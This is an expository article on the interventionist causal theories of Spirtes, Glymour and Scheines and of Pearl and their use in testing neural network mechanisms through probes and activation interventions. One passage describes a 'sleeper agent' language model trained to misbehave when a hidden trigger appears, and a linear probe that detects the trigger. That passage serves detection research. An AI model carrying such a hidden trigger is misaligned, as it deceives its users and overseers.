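# Interventionist causality in Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines and in Pearl, and its use in testing neural network mechanisms

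## Why explaining a neural network calls for causal experiments

Interventionism is a theory of causation on which X causes Y when setting X from outside, while leaving the system's other rules unchanged, would change Y. The theory suits fields where correlations mislead. For example, a falling barometer goes with a coming storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. In the 1990s two research programmes gave the idea a mathematical form. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines (SGS for short), philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1993. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, developed a parallel framework, which he presented in *Causality* (2000). Since about 2020, researchers have used this mathematics to state and test claims about what happens between an artificial neural network's input and output. Their field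 is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on the meaning of the term, traces it to the "causal mechanisms" of the older literature.

### What the weights leave unexplained

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or lists of numbers that stand for words, and passes them through several layers of units to produce a prediction. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on, called its activation, changes with the input, while the weights stay the same. An automatic training procedure finds the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs come close to the desired ones, so there is no designer to ask what a given unit is for.

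Anyone who has the file of weights can reproduce every step of this arithmetic. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about such a system. But people lack an account they can follow. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab lists the kinds of questions that lead people to seek explanations, such as whether the model handles a specific kind of input, treats all groups fairly, or is safe to deploy. Tracing the multiplications answers none of these questions, because each trace explains only one output for one input.

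The same gap undermines a common argument about language models. Someone observes that a model only multiplies matrices, or only predicts the next word, and takes this to settle what capacities the model has. Millière and Buckner (2024) call this the re-description fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. The observation is true of every such model, whatever its weights compute, so it cannot settle what capacities a particular model has.

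A neural network can therefore be described at two levels. The low-level description consists of weights and activations. A high-level description is a short algorithm over quantities that people have names for, such as "the sum of the first two numbers" or "the relation between these two nouns". Geiger and colleagues compare this to the study of weather or of an economy, where many small variables interact and researchers look for a few large ones that summarise them. They also borrow from the vision scientist David Marr, who placed an algorithmic level between a system's physical detail and its outward behaviour. High-level descriptions are easy to invent, but it is hard to tell whether one is true of a particular network or only plausible.

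### Does the adder first compute x + y?

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical network that takes in three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and always outputs their sum. A person might add x and y first and then add z. Does the network do that too?

A network's outputs alone do not show how it computes them. A network that computes x + y and then adds z gives 6 for the input (1, 2, 3). So does one that starts with y + z, one that adds all three numbers in a single step, and one that has stored the sums for all thousand possible inputs in a table. These four networks agree on every input. Millière and Buckner argue that inputs and outputs are also insufficient evidence about the mechanism inside a language model, because high test scores could come from reasoning or from memorised patterns in the training text.

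The wiring diagram doesn't help either. In the Stanford AI Lab version of the example, the network has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three units, each of which receives x, y and z. The connections allow every route the algorithm might take, so the diagram doesn't show which one the network uses.

The answer to the question is yes only if some activation in the network carries the value of x + y and the output depends on that activation in the way the algorithm requires, by adding z to it. Much early work on the insides of networks gave evidence for the first condition but did not establish the second.

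### Reading information off a network

Much of that work uses probes, small models that researchers train to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. To probe the adder for x + y, one runs it on many inputs, records the activations at a chosen place, and labels each record with the true value of x + y. One then fits a simple model, often just a weighted sum, to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on records held back from the fitting. High accuracy means that the information is present at that place in a form the probe can extract, but low accuracy doesn't show that it is absent, since its form may be too complicated for the probe.

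An invented network has two inputs, p and q, and two hidden units. The first unit computes 2p + q, and the second copies q. The output is three times the first unit's activation, and the second unit has no outgoing connections. For p = 1 and q = 4, the activations are 6 and 4 and the output is 18. A probe on the second unit recovers q without error. Yet setting that unit to 9 leaves the output at 18, while setting the first unit to 7 changes the output to 21.

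The network uses q, which reaches the output through the first unit, but the copy has no effect on the output. Over many inputs, the copy will still correlate with the output because a larger q raises both, just as low air pressure influences both the barometer and the weather. Recorded activations and outputs alone, however many, cannot distinguish a unit that affects the output from one that only shares a cause with it.

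Geiger and colleagues build the corresponding case for the three-number adder. Its three hidden units hold x + y, x + y + z, and z, and the output gives weight 1 to the second unit and weight 0 to the other two. Probes for x + y and z, the values the two-step algorithm needs, succeed perfectly with hardly any training, because the activations are those values. Yet the network adds all three numbers at once, so it does not implement the two-step algorithm.

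Trained networks appear to pose the same problem as these rigged ones, although one might expect training to remove units that do nothing. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in one noun, and some contained "not", which reverses the direction of the inference: "dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance". The natural algorithm works out the relation between the two nouns, then reverses it if "not" is present, so the question has the same form as the one about x + y. They probed 36 places in the network for the noun relation and could read it at 34 of them. That result is compatible with the algorithm, as they say, but it barely narrows down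 where the network might use the relation, and it doesn't show that the network uses it at all.

We should expect such abundance. Every activation in a network is a function of the input, so whatever a person could work out from the input has a fair chance of being recoverable from later activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on interpreting probe scores, cites findings that probes reach high accuracy even on networks with random weights, and adds that a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself.

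In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a partial remedy for the worry about flexible probes. Researchers would also train the probe on a control task with randomly assigned labels, and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang called the difference selectivity. A large difference suggests that the probe found structure in the activations and did not just memorise labels. The 34 successful places in the BERT study also passed this check. Selectivity measures whether the information comes from the network or the probe, but not whether the network uses it, so the idle copy of q would pass easily.

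Some researchers have compared probe results with the effects of changing a network. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and measured how much its behaviour changed. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which builds on their work, they concluded that ordinary probe performance does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. Geiger and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2021 on a harder set of sentence pairs. They could detect the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every place they probed, but when they swapped activations between inputs, they found only a few places where the relation affected the model's behaviour.

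Millière and Buckner use an analogy to illustrate that information can be recovered from a system that doesn't represent it. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would infer that the pond represents the word.

Probes are still useful when it only matters whether information is present in a network. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for a "sleeper agent", a language model trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in its input. A simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Such a detector can work even if the information it reads doesn't cause the misbehavior. For claims about mechanism, the same survey recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and testing them with other experiments.

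### Mechanism as a claim about change

Those other experiments change something. In the invented network, setting the copy of q to 9 and looking at the output showed that the copy was idle. Interventionism defines causal claims in general by the effects of such changes. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, gives the philosopher James Woodward's version, in which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, when all other variables in the system stay fixed. Unlike correlation, this relation has a direction. Changing the first hidden unit changes the output, but overwriting the output does not change the hidden unit.

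A claim about a mechanism is therefore a claim about what would change if a part were set differently. Saying that the adder first computes x + y at a certain place implies predictions about what it would output if that place held another sum, even one that does not match the x and y supplied. A probe cannot test these predictions, because it only observes the network in states that ordinary inputs produce.

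*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a simple example of an intervention. A network with two hidden units classifies pairs of truth values, and a positive output means "true". On the input (false, true), its hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, so the network classifies the input as "false". Setting the first activation to 1.34 and leaving the second unchanged raises the output to 0.48, which changes the classification to "true". The output rises by 1.68, the same amount as the activation.

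The weights of a network already fix the result of every intervention, and for a network this small one could read the result off the weights. For a large network, the practical way to find the result is to run the altered network. Although this experiment adds no low-level fact that the weights don't already determine, it tests whether a short description of the network still agrees with the full low-level description when parts of the network change.

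Neural networks are unusually well suited to such tests. A biologist who removes a gene or stimulates a patch of brain cannot fully control what else changes. Geiger and colleagues point out that a neural network is a closed and controlled system in which researchers can observe and manipulate every quantity, so they avoid the usual problem of unmeasured causes. The results can still be hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that even if performance stays the same after researchers remove some information, the network may have been using it, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route.

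### From causal modelling to network research

Researchers were altering activations before they had a theory of what the alterations proved. In their 2020 study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues took a step towards one by adopting the philosopher Thomas Icard's idea that an algorithm is itself a causal model. Its variables have values, and one can ask what it would return if a variable had a different value. One can then ask the same question about the network and compare the answers. They described their method as "not yet formally grounded". In the same year, Jesse Vig and colleagues used interventions and Pearl's analysis of direct and indirect effects to trace gender bias in a language model to a small number of units.

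The formal grounding came in 2021. In June, Geiger and colleagues adopted the causal modelling literature's definition of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. In December, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) named "formal interventionist theories of causality" as the source of its approach and cited SGS and Pearl for them. The 2023 paper on causal abstraction cites SGS, Pearl and Woodward for its definition of an intervention.

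Treating a network as a causal model means claiming that its units affect one another in ways an intervention can reveal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damaged layers, distinguishes this from the claim that networks learn causal models of their training data or reason about causes. Even a network that has learned only spurious correlations has an internal causal structure.

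SGS relate statistical data to causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. They explain which correlations a graph permits, what data can reveal about an unknown graph, and how to predict the result of a manipulation (their word for an intervention) from data collected without one. Pearl provides a calculus of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable's direct causes determine its value. An intervention replaces an equation, and the notation do(X = x) distinguishes setting X to x from observing that X is x. The equations also yield counterfactuals, which state what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different.

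A neural network fits Pearl's format almost directly. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the hidden layers and Y is the output. These equations are already a structural causal model in Pearl's sense. The work of SGS fits less closely, because much of it is about finding the arrows when experiments are impossible, and a network's code already specifies the arrows between units. But the code doesn't identify the variables of the algorithm, and no unit in the adder is labelled "x + y". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that a computational model becomes a causal model only once someone has chosen how to divide it into variables and what counts as an intervention on them.

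## How Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines define and predict the effect of a manipulation

In an invented population, 30% of people smoke. Smoking stains the fingers, so 80% of smokers have yellow fingers, compared with 10% of non-smokers. Smoking also causes cancer, which 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop. Yellow fingers have no effect on cancer.

Out of 1,000 such people, 240 smokers and 70 non-smokers have yellow fingers. On average 24 of these smokers and 0.7 of these non-smokers will develop cancer, so the risk among people with yellow fingers is 24.7 in 310, or about 0.080. The risk in the whole population is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037. If somebody paints everyone's fingers yellow, the risk stays at 0.037, because painting doesn't change who smokes.

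The number we need depends on our purpose. Spirtes points out in *Introduction to Causal Inference* (2010) that if moderate wine drinkers have fewer heart attacks, an insurer can charge them less, even if wealth explains both their drinking and their lower rate of heart attacks. An epidemiologist who wants to know whether to encourage wine drinking needs to know what the rate of heart attacks would be in a population that had changed its drinking habits, which nobody has yet observed.

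### Causal graphs and three assumptions

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, obtain the second number by combining the probabilities with a causal graph, because data on smoking, fingers and cancer are not enough to determine it. In this example, the graph has one arrow from smoking to yellow fingers and another from smoking to cancer. The arrows in a causal graph cannot form a loop. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on the chosen variables. Striking a match is a direct cause of the flame if the graph contains only those two events, but an indirect cause if the graph also includes the heating of the match tip.

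The causal Markov condition connects the graph with probabilities. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. The condition states that, given the values of its direct causes, a variable is independent of every other variable except its direct and indirect effects. For example, once we know that a child is infected with chicken pox, learning that she caught it at a daycare centre doesn't change the probability that she will get a rash. In the smoking example, yellow fingers and cancer are independent among smokers and among non-smokers, although they are correlated in the whole population.

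Because of this condition, the probability of any combination of values breaks into one factor for each variable, conditional on its direct causes. With S for smoking, Y for yellow fingers and C for cancer:

P(S, Y, C) = P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(C | S)

The condition can fail if the graph omits a common cause. Density and electrical conductivity are independent within a pile of copper pennies or a pile of lead ones, but dependent in a mixed pile, because the metal influences both. A set of variables is causally sufficient if it contains every common cause of two or more of its members, apart from causes that have the same value throughout the population. For the mixed pile, the set of density and conductivity is not causally sufficient, but adding the type of metal as a variable makes it so.

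Spirtes and colleagues use the same idea to defend the causal Markov condition against several objections from philosophers. One objection concerns a television with an unreliable switch. Even when we know that someone has pressed the switch, hearing sound makes a picture more likely, so sound and picture are not independent given the switch. They reply that the graph lacks a variable for whether the circuit has closed, which accounts for both the sound and the picture. They consider the objection from quantum mechanics more serious. Measurements on pairs of distant particles show correlations that no common cause seems to explain, and Spirtes and colleagues accept that the condition appears to be false there unless influences can act instantly over a distance. They keep the condition for larger systems because experimenters already rely on it whenever they look for the cause of an unexpected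 correlation.

The Markov condition lists independences that must hold, but others could hold as well. The Faithfulness condition rules these out by assuming that the only independences in the data are those the graph entails. In 1951 the statistician E. H. Simpson published a table of invented numbers that violates this condition. Among the men, 8 of 13 treated patients survive (62%) and 4 of 7 untreated ones (57%). Among the women, 12 of 27 treated patients survive (44%) and 2 of 5 untreated ones (40%). Treated patients survive more often in both groups, but when the groups are combined, exactly half of the treated and half of the untreated patients survive. This happens because women receive the treatment more often and survive less often, which cancels the treatment's benefit in the combined group.

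The natural graph has arrows from sex to treatment, from sex to survival and from treatment to survival. Treatment and survival are independent in Simpson's numbers, but the graph doesn't entail this, so the numbers are unfaithful to it. The only graph they are faithful to has arrows from treatment and survival into sex, which would absurdly make sex an effect of both.

Such exact cancellation should be rare. Spirtes and colleagues prove this for linear models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. If the weights and the amounts of noise come from any continuous distribution, a zero correlation (or partial correlation) that the graph does not entail has probability zero. They expected a similar result for variables with a finite number of values but had not proved it. They admit that the argument may not convince everyone. A missing arrow corresponds to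 a weight of exactly zero, which also has probability zero, so the same reasoning would imply that everything causes everything else.

### The manipulation theorem

Spirtes and colleagues represent a manipulation by adding a variable to the graph. In their example, a ban on smoking, the added variable is Ban Smoking, which has an arrow to smoking and is off in the actual population and on in the hypothetical one. The unmanipulated distribution is the distribution of the other variables given that the ban is off, and the manipulated distribution is their distribution given that it is on. This makes the effect of a manipulation an ordinary conditional probability in the larger graph.

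For a change in the added variable to count as a manipulation, no variable in the original graph may have an arrow into it, and the change must alter the distribution of the original variables. The variables that receive an arrow from it are the ones it manipulates directly. The manipulation theorem then gives the probabilities after the change:

P_Man(all variables) = product of P_Man(X | direct causes of X after the change), for each directly manipulated X, × product of P_Unman(X | direct causes of X before the change), for every other X

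To predict the effect of a manipulation, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines replace the factors for the variables that the manipulation directly changes and keep all the others. Pearl has an equivalent formula.

Painting everyone's fingers yellow replaces only the factor for yellow fingers, P(Y | S), which changes from 0.8 for smokers and 0.1 for non-smokers to 1 for everyone. The factors for smoking and cancer don't change, so the cancer risk is 0.3 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.037. A successful smoking ban replaces the factor for smoking instead, and the theorem predicts that the cancer risk falls to 0.01 and that 10% of people still have yellow fingers.

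The book's example is slightly harder, because drinking influences both smoking and cancer. Suppose that half of the population drinks, that 60% of drinkers and 20% of non-drinkers smoke, and that among non-smokers the cancer risk is 0.04 for drinkers and 0.01 for the rest. Since many drinkers smoke, only a third of non-smokers drink, and the risk among non-smokers is 0.02. After a ban on smoking, everyone is a non-smoker, so half of non-smokers drink and the risk is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.025. The theorem gives the correct risk because it keeps the proportion of drinkers in the population fixed and takes only the risk for each group from the data on non-smokers.

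A complete ban removes the arrow from drinking to smoking, since drinkers no longer smoke more than others. A weaker policy that only makes smoking less likely keeps the arrow but changes the probability of smoking given whether someone drinks. The definition of a manipulation therefore covers more than setting a variable to a fixed value.

The theorem follows from the Markov condition, but applying it requires knowing the graph and which variables the policy directly changes. If a smoking ban also leads people to drink more, it manipulates two variables, and a prediction that treats it as manipulating only smoking will be wrong. Spirtes and colleagues see blind and double-blind trials as ways to ensure that an experiment directly changes only the treatment. Spirtes and Scheines later examined manipulations whose descriptions don't specify which of several changes takes place.

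Two further assumptions are easier to overlook. The first is that the arrows do not reverse. A car's engine normally turns its wheels, but when the car rolls downhill the wheels can turn the engine, and no single graph without loops covers both cases. The second is that members of the population do not affect one another, unless the graph represents this. For example, the danger of riding in a small car depends partly on the size of the other cars on the road. An insurer-funded study found more deaths among the occupants of smaller cars, and others concluded that making all American cars smaller would increase road deaths. The finding does not support that conclusion, because the policy would also change the size of the other cars.

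### A theory without a definition of causation

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines "advocate no definition of causation", whereas Woodward's interventionism explains what it means for X to cause Y in terms of interventions on X. They add that people who analyse causes as probabilities, or as counterfactuals, could accept their assumptions with "suitable metaphysical gyrations".

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines define direct causation using the notion of a cause. Roughly, C is a direct cause of A if C belongs to a minimal set of A's causes that would bring A about whatever values the other variables took. Their account of manipulation also relies on the notion of a cause, because it presupposes a graph whose arrows stand for direct causes. Neither account reduces causation to something non-causal.

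They defend this by comparing causation with probability. Philosophers still disagree about whether a probability is, for example, a long-run frequency or a degree of belief, and every account is unclear in places. Mathematicians nevertheless gave probability a clear set of axioms, and the theory became very useful. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* similarly proposes axioms for how causes, probabilities and manipulations constrain one another. An experimental result that matches the manipulation theorem's prediction therefore supports a particular graph without favoring any philosophical account of causation.

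### Inferring the graph from data

When the causal graph is unknown, the book's main search procedure, the PC algorithm, starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It deletes the line between any two variables that are independent, then between any two that are independent given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Each deletion relies on the Faithfulness condition, because it assumes that the independence reflects a missing arrow and not causal effects that cancel out.

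The algorithm then looks for places where X and Z each have a line to Y but not to each other. If it deleted the line between X and Z without taking Y into account, the arrows must be X → Y ← Z, since every other arrangement would make X and Z dependent. For example, an empty fuel tank and a dead battery are independent, and each stops a car from starting. If the car doesn't start and the battery turns out to be fine, an empty tank becomes more likely. When two independent variables become dependent once we learn the value of a third, this is a sign that they both cause the third. Finally, the algorithm adds any arrows it needs to avoid loops and further common effects of this kind.

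On the yellow-fingers data, it deletes the line between fingers and cancer, because the two are independent given smoking. Two lines remain, from smoking to fingers and from smoking to cancer, and neither has a direction. Three graphs fit:

| Graph | Cancer risk if everyone's fingers are painted yellow |
|---|---|
| fingers ← smoking → cancer | 0.037 |
| fingers ← smoking ← cancer | 0.037 |
| fingers → smoking → cancer | 0.080 |

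All three entail the same independences and can produce the same data, so no amount of data on these variables can show which is right, even though they imply different effects of paint. Two graphs are equivalent in this sense if they join the same pairs of variables and share every common effect whose two causes are not joined. The algorithm returns the whole class of equivalent graphs.

Background knowledge or additional variables can narrow the class. Spirtes and colleagues treat it as obvious that yellow fingers cannot cause smoking, which rules out the third graph. Suppose a study also measures two unrelated causes of smoking, such as the price of cigarettes and whether a person's parents smoked, that affect fingers and cancer only through smoking. These causes are independent in general but dependent given smoking, so the algorithm directs both arrows into smoking. It can then direct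 the arrows from smoking to fingers and cancer, because the reverse directions would create common effects that the data exclude.

The book's procedure can handle fairly large problems. Two researchers simulated 20,000 patients from a medical model with 37 variables and 46 arrows, and the procedure recovered most of the model in a few minutes. But its guarantees hold only if the variables are causally sufficient, the same graph holds for every member of the population, the data are faithful to that graph, and every statistical test gives the right result. Spirtes and colleagues concede that these conditions often fail in practice. Mistakes can also spread, because the procedure may use one wrong pair of arrows to set the direction of many others.

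A causal graph is also difficult to check, because its predictions are about manipulated populations, which may not exist. Spirtes describes this difficulty as a serious obstacle to improving search algorithms.

### What carries over to a neural network

This obstacle is much smaller for a neural network, because researchers can test each prediction directly and the code already specifies the arrows between units.

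The Markov condition also holds for an ordinary neural network if the entire input is treated as a single variable. Glymour (2009), in *Causation and Statistical Inference*, notes that the condition must hold if each variable's direct causes determine its value and the variables without causes are independent of one another. An ordinary network meets the first requirement exactly. The second usually fails if each pixel of an image is a separate variable, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness although neither affects the other inside the network.

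The manipulation theorem describes what researchers do when they overwrite an activation in a neural network. Each factor in the theorem's formula gives probability 1 to the value that the weights produce from the preceding activations, and 0 to every other value. Overwriting an activation replaces its factor and leaves the others unchanged, because the rest of the network runs as usual.

A neural network can violate the Faithfulness condition. For example, a network might take an input X that is 0, 1, 2 or 3, equally often, and compute H₁ = max(0, X − 1) and then H₂ = max(0, H₁ − 1). For the four inputs, H₁ is 0, 0, 1 and 2, and H₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1. The true graph, X → H₁ → H₂, entails that X and H₂ are independent given H₁. But H₁ and H₂ are also independent given X, because X determines both, and the graph does not entail this. The PC algorithm would therefore delete both the line between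 X and H₂ and the line between H₁ and H₂, leaving H₂ with no causes, even though setting H₁ to 2 makes H₂ equal to 1 for every input.

Spirtes and colleagues note that the Faithfulness condition can fail when variables are deterministically related. They give a rule for finding some of the extra independences that such relations create, but no search algorithm for these cases. If a researcher recorded only some of the activations, the missing ones would act like noise and the remaining relations would no longer look deterministic. But the recorded variables would then probably be causally insufficient, because a unit usually feeds many units in the next layer and leaving it out removes a common cause.

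Cancelling paths cause trouble even for experiments. Suppose a unit A feeds both a unit B and the output C, while U is another input, independent of A:

B = 2A + U
C = 3B − 6A

The path through B adds 6A to C and the direct path subtracts 6A, so C is always 3U. A and C are therefore independent in the data even though an arrow connects them. From data on A, B and C, the PC algorithm would infer A → B ← C, which omits the arrow from A to C and makes C a cause of B. Knowing the order of the layers prevents the error about B and C but does not restore the arrow from A to C.

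With A = 1 and U = 5, B is 7 and C is 15. Setting A to 2 raises B to 9 but leaves C at 15, so changing A alone doesn't show that A affects C. If one also holds B at 7, C falls to 9. The proof that exact cancellation has probability zero offers limited reassurance here, because training selects the weights for their joint effect on the output rather than drawing them at random. The partial compensation between layers that *The Hydra Effect* found in language models raises a similar worry.

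The choice of variables can mislead a search too. Spirtes and colleagues describe a variable B that influences two later variables, A and C, to different degrees. Suppose A and C are scaled to have equal variance, then replaced with their sum and their difference. These new variables are uncorrelated overall but correlated given B. Two causes of a common effect show the same pattern, so a search would infer that the sum and the difference cause B, although B came first. They note that the slightest change in the scaling removes this false result. Still, the quantities in a proposed algorithm may well correspond to combinations of activations, so knowing a network's wiring isn't enough to establish how those quantities affect one another.

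A causal graph also doesn't specify how each variable is computed from its causes. In the book, the same graph represents an electronic AND gate, which passes current only if both of its inputs carry current, and a device that adds two voltages. The two devices differ in their probabilities, and the theorem can use a probability only where the unmanipulated data define it. In unmanipulated runs of the network above, H₁ never exceeds 2. If a researcher sets H₁ to 5, those runs provide no probability for H₂ given that value, but the rule H₂ = max(0, H₁ − 1) gives 4.

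## How Pearl defines interventions and counterfactuals with structural equations

Pearl's framework starts from equations such as H₂ = max(0, H₁ − 1). In a structural causal model, each variable that the model explains has one equation, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes. These equations determine both the causal graph and the probabilities that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines start from.

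Pearl calls the variables that the equations compute "endogenous". The "exogenous" variables stand for everything the model leaves unexplained, and they have a probability distribution but no equations. If the equations contain no loops, the values of the exogenous variables determine the values of all the endogenous ones.

The invented population of smokers can be put in this form. Each person has three outside variables, U_S, U_Y and U_C, which are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The equations for smoking (S), yellow fingers (Y) and cancer (C) are:

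S = 1 if U_S < 0.3, otherwise 0
Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.7S, otherwise 0
C = 1 if U_C < 0.01 + 0.09S, otherwise 0

These equations reproduce the earlier percentages, but they also contain information about individuals. For example, a person whose U_C is 0.05 develops cancer if she smokes and stays healthy if she doesn't. The probabilities alone don't imply anything so specific about one person.

The causal graph has an arrow into each inside variable from every other inside variable in its equation. The causal Markov condition holds here because the three outside variables are independent. Pearl also allows outside variables to be correlated, for instance because an unmeasured gene influences both smoking and cancer. The condition can then fail.

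Structural equations, unlike ordinary algebraic equations, have a direction. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), gives the example y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom, and u covers everything else that affects the symptom. The equation means that x and u determine y. Algebra lets us rewrite it as x = (y − u)/β, but that form wrongly suggests that the symptom causes the disease. Pearl also assumes that the equations are autonomous, meaning that each one stays the same when another changes.

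### An intervention replaces one equation

The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model. Painting everyone's fingers yellow replaces the second equation above with Y = 1. The equation for cancer doesn't contain Y, so the cancer risk stays at 0.037. P(C | Y = 1) is the cancer risk in the original model among people whose fingers turned yellow without intervention, which is the earlier figure of 0.080.

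Observing and intervening can even lead to opposite conclusions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and 95% of them do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

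Of 1,000 patients, 290 take the drug and 215 of them (74%) survive. Of the 710 who don't take it, 227 (32%) survive. Survival is higher among treated patients because doctors give the drug mainly to people it helps. The intervention do(drug = 1) replaces the doctors' rule with a constant, so everyone takes the drug and only the 250 resistant patients survive. If nobody takes it, 400 survive. The doctors' selective use leaves 442 survivors, more than either uniform policy.

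When the outside variables are independent, Pearl's definition leads to a formula called the truncated factorisation:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = product of P(vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ), for every variable Vᵢ except X

This holds for combinations of values in which X equals x, and all other combinations have probability 0. It matches the manipulation theorem of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, for the following reasons:

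1. Without an intervention, the probability of a combination of values is the product of one factor for each variable. The factor for Vᵢ is the probability that its equation, given its direct causes, produces the value vᵢ.
2. do(X = x) doesn't change the equation or the outside variable of any Vᵢ other than X, so those factors stay the same.
3. The manipulation theorem keeps the same factors and multiplies them by P_Man(X | direct causes of X). If the manipulation sets X to x, this new factor is 1 when X equals x and 0 otherwise, which leaves Pearl's formula.

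For a policy that only changes the probabilities of X, such as one that makes smoking less likely, Pearl's framework replaces the equation for X with a different equation instead of a constant.

The agreement traces back to a lecture that Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991. Economists had modelled interventions by altering equations since the 1940s, but Pearl credits the lecture with showing him how this connects to graphs. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, one of Spirtes's slides illustrated how a causal diagram changes when someone manipulates a variable. Pearl described that slide, combined with deterministic equations, as the key to his own account.

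### What would have happened in a particular case

Structural equations can also answer questions about a single case. Suppose the model is Y = 2X + U, and in one case X was 1 and Y was 5. To find what Y would have been if X had been 2, Pearl uses three steps:

1. Abduction: work out the outside variables from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U was 3.
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = 2.
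3. Prediction: compute Y in the altered model, keeping the same U. The answer is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

The first step distinguishes a counterfactual from an ordinary prediction about an intervention. If U averages 0 in the population, do(X = 2) leads to an average Y of 4. But in this case Y would have been 7, because U was 3 and changing X would not have changed U.

Pearl (2014) applies the procedure to a student called Joe, whose test score depends on a treatment and on how much he studies. The treatment also affects his study time:

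study time = 0.5 × treatment + ε₂
score = 0.7 × treatment + 0.4 × study time + ε₃

Joe's treatment was 0.5, his study time 1.0 and his score 1.9, so ε₃ was 1.9 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 1.15. If he had studied twice as much, his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 1.15 = 2.3. His treatment stays at 0.5 because study time doesn't affect it. ε₂ no longer matters because the intervention has replaced the equation that contains it.

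The facts of a case are often compatible with several values of the outside variables, so the first step gives each value a probability. In the drug example, 483 of the 1,000 patients go without the drug and die. On average 10.5 of them are resistant, so the drug would have saved about 2% of this group. Another 227 patients survive without the drug, and it would have killed about 89% of them. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no experiment could measure the 2% figure directly, because nobody can revive the patients who died and treat them.

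### Three levels of causal question

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question, and researchers have recently begun using them to grade claims about neural networks. Questions of association concern what observing one variable indicates about another. Questions of intervention concern what would happen if someone set a variable. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Pearl's direct and indirect effects, which separate the part of an effect that passes through a mediator from the rest, belong to the counterfactual level.

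Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Guessing tails instead of heads has no effect on the chance of winning, so the interventional effect is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

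Evidence at one level usually doesn't settle questions at the next. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with three models of a treatment (X) and survival (Y), where U₁ and U₂ are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1:

| Model | Equations | Survival among treated and among untreated patients in the data | Survival if everyone is treated | Would treated patients who died have survived untreated? |
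|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X = U₁; Y = U₂ | 50% in both groups | 50% | No |
| B | X = 1 if U₁ = U₂, otherwise 0; Y = U₁, except that Y = 1 if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 | 50% in both groups | 75% | No |
| C | X = U₁; Y = U₂ if X = 1, and 1 − U₂ if X = 0 | 50% in both groups | 50% | Yes |

Observational data cannot distinguish any of these models from the others. In model B, the treatment saves patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, but they never receive it unless somebody intervenes, because X is 1 only when U₁ and U₂ are equal. A randomised trial would reveal this benefit and so distinguish B from A and C.

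No trial can distinguish model A from model C. In model A the treatment does nothing, while in model C it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. Both models predict 50% survival with and without treatment. They differ in how the same patient would fare under both conditions, but each patient in a trial either receives the treatment or doesn't.

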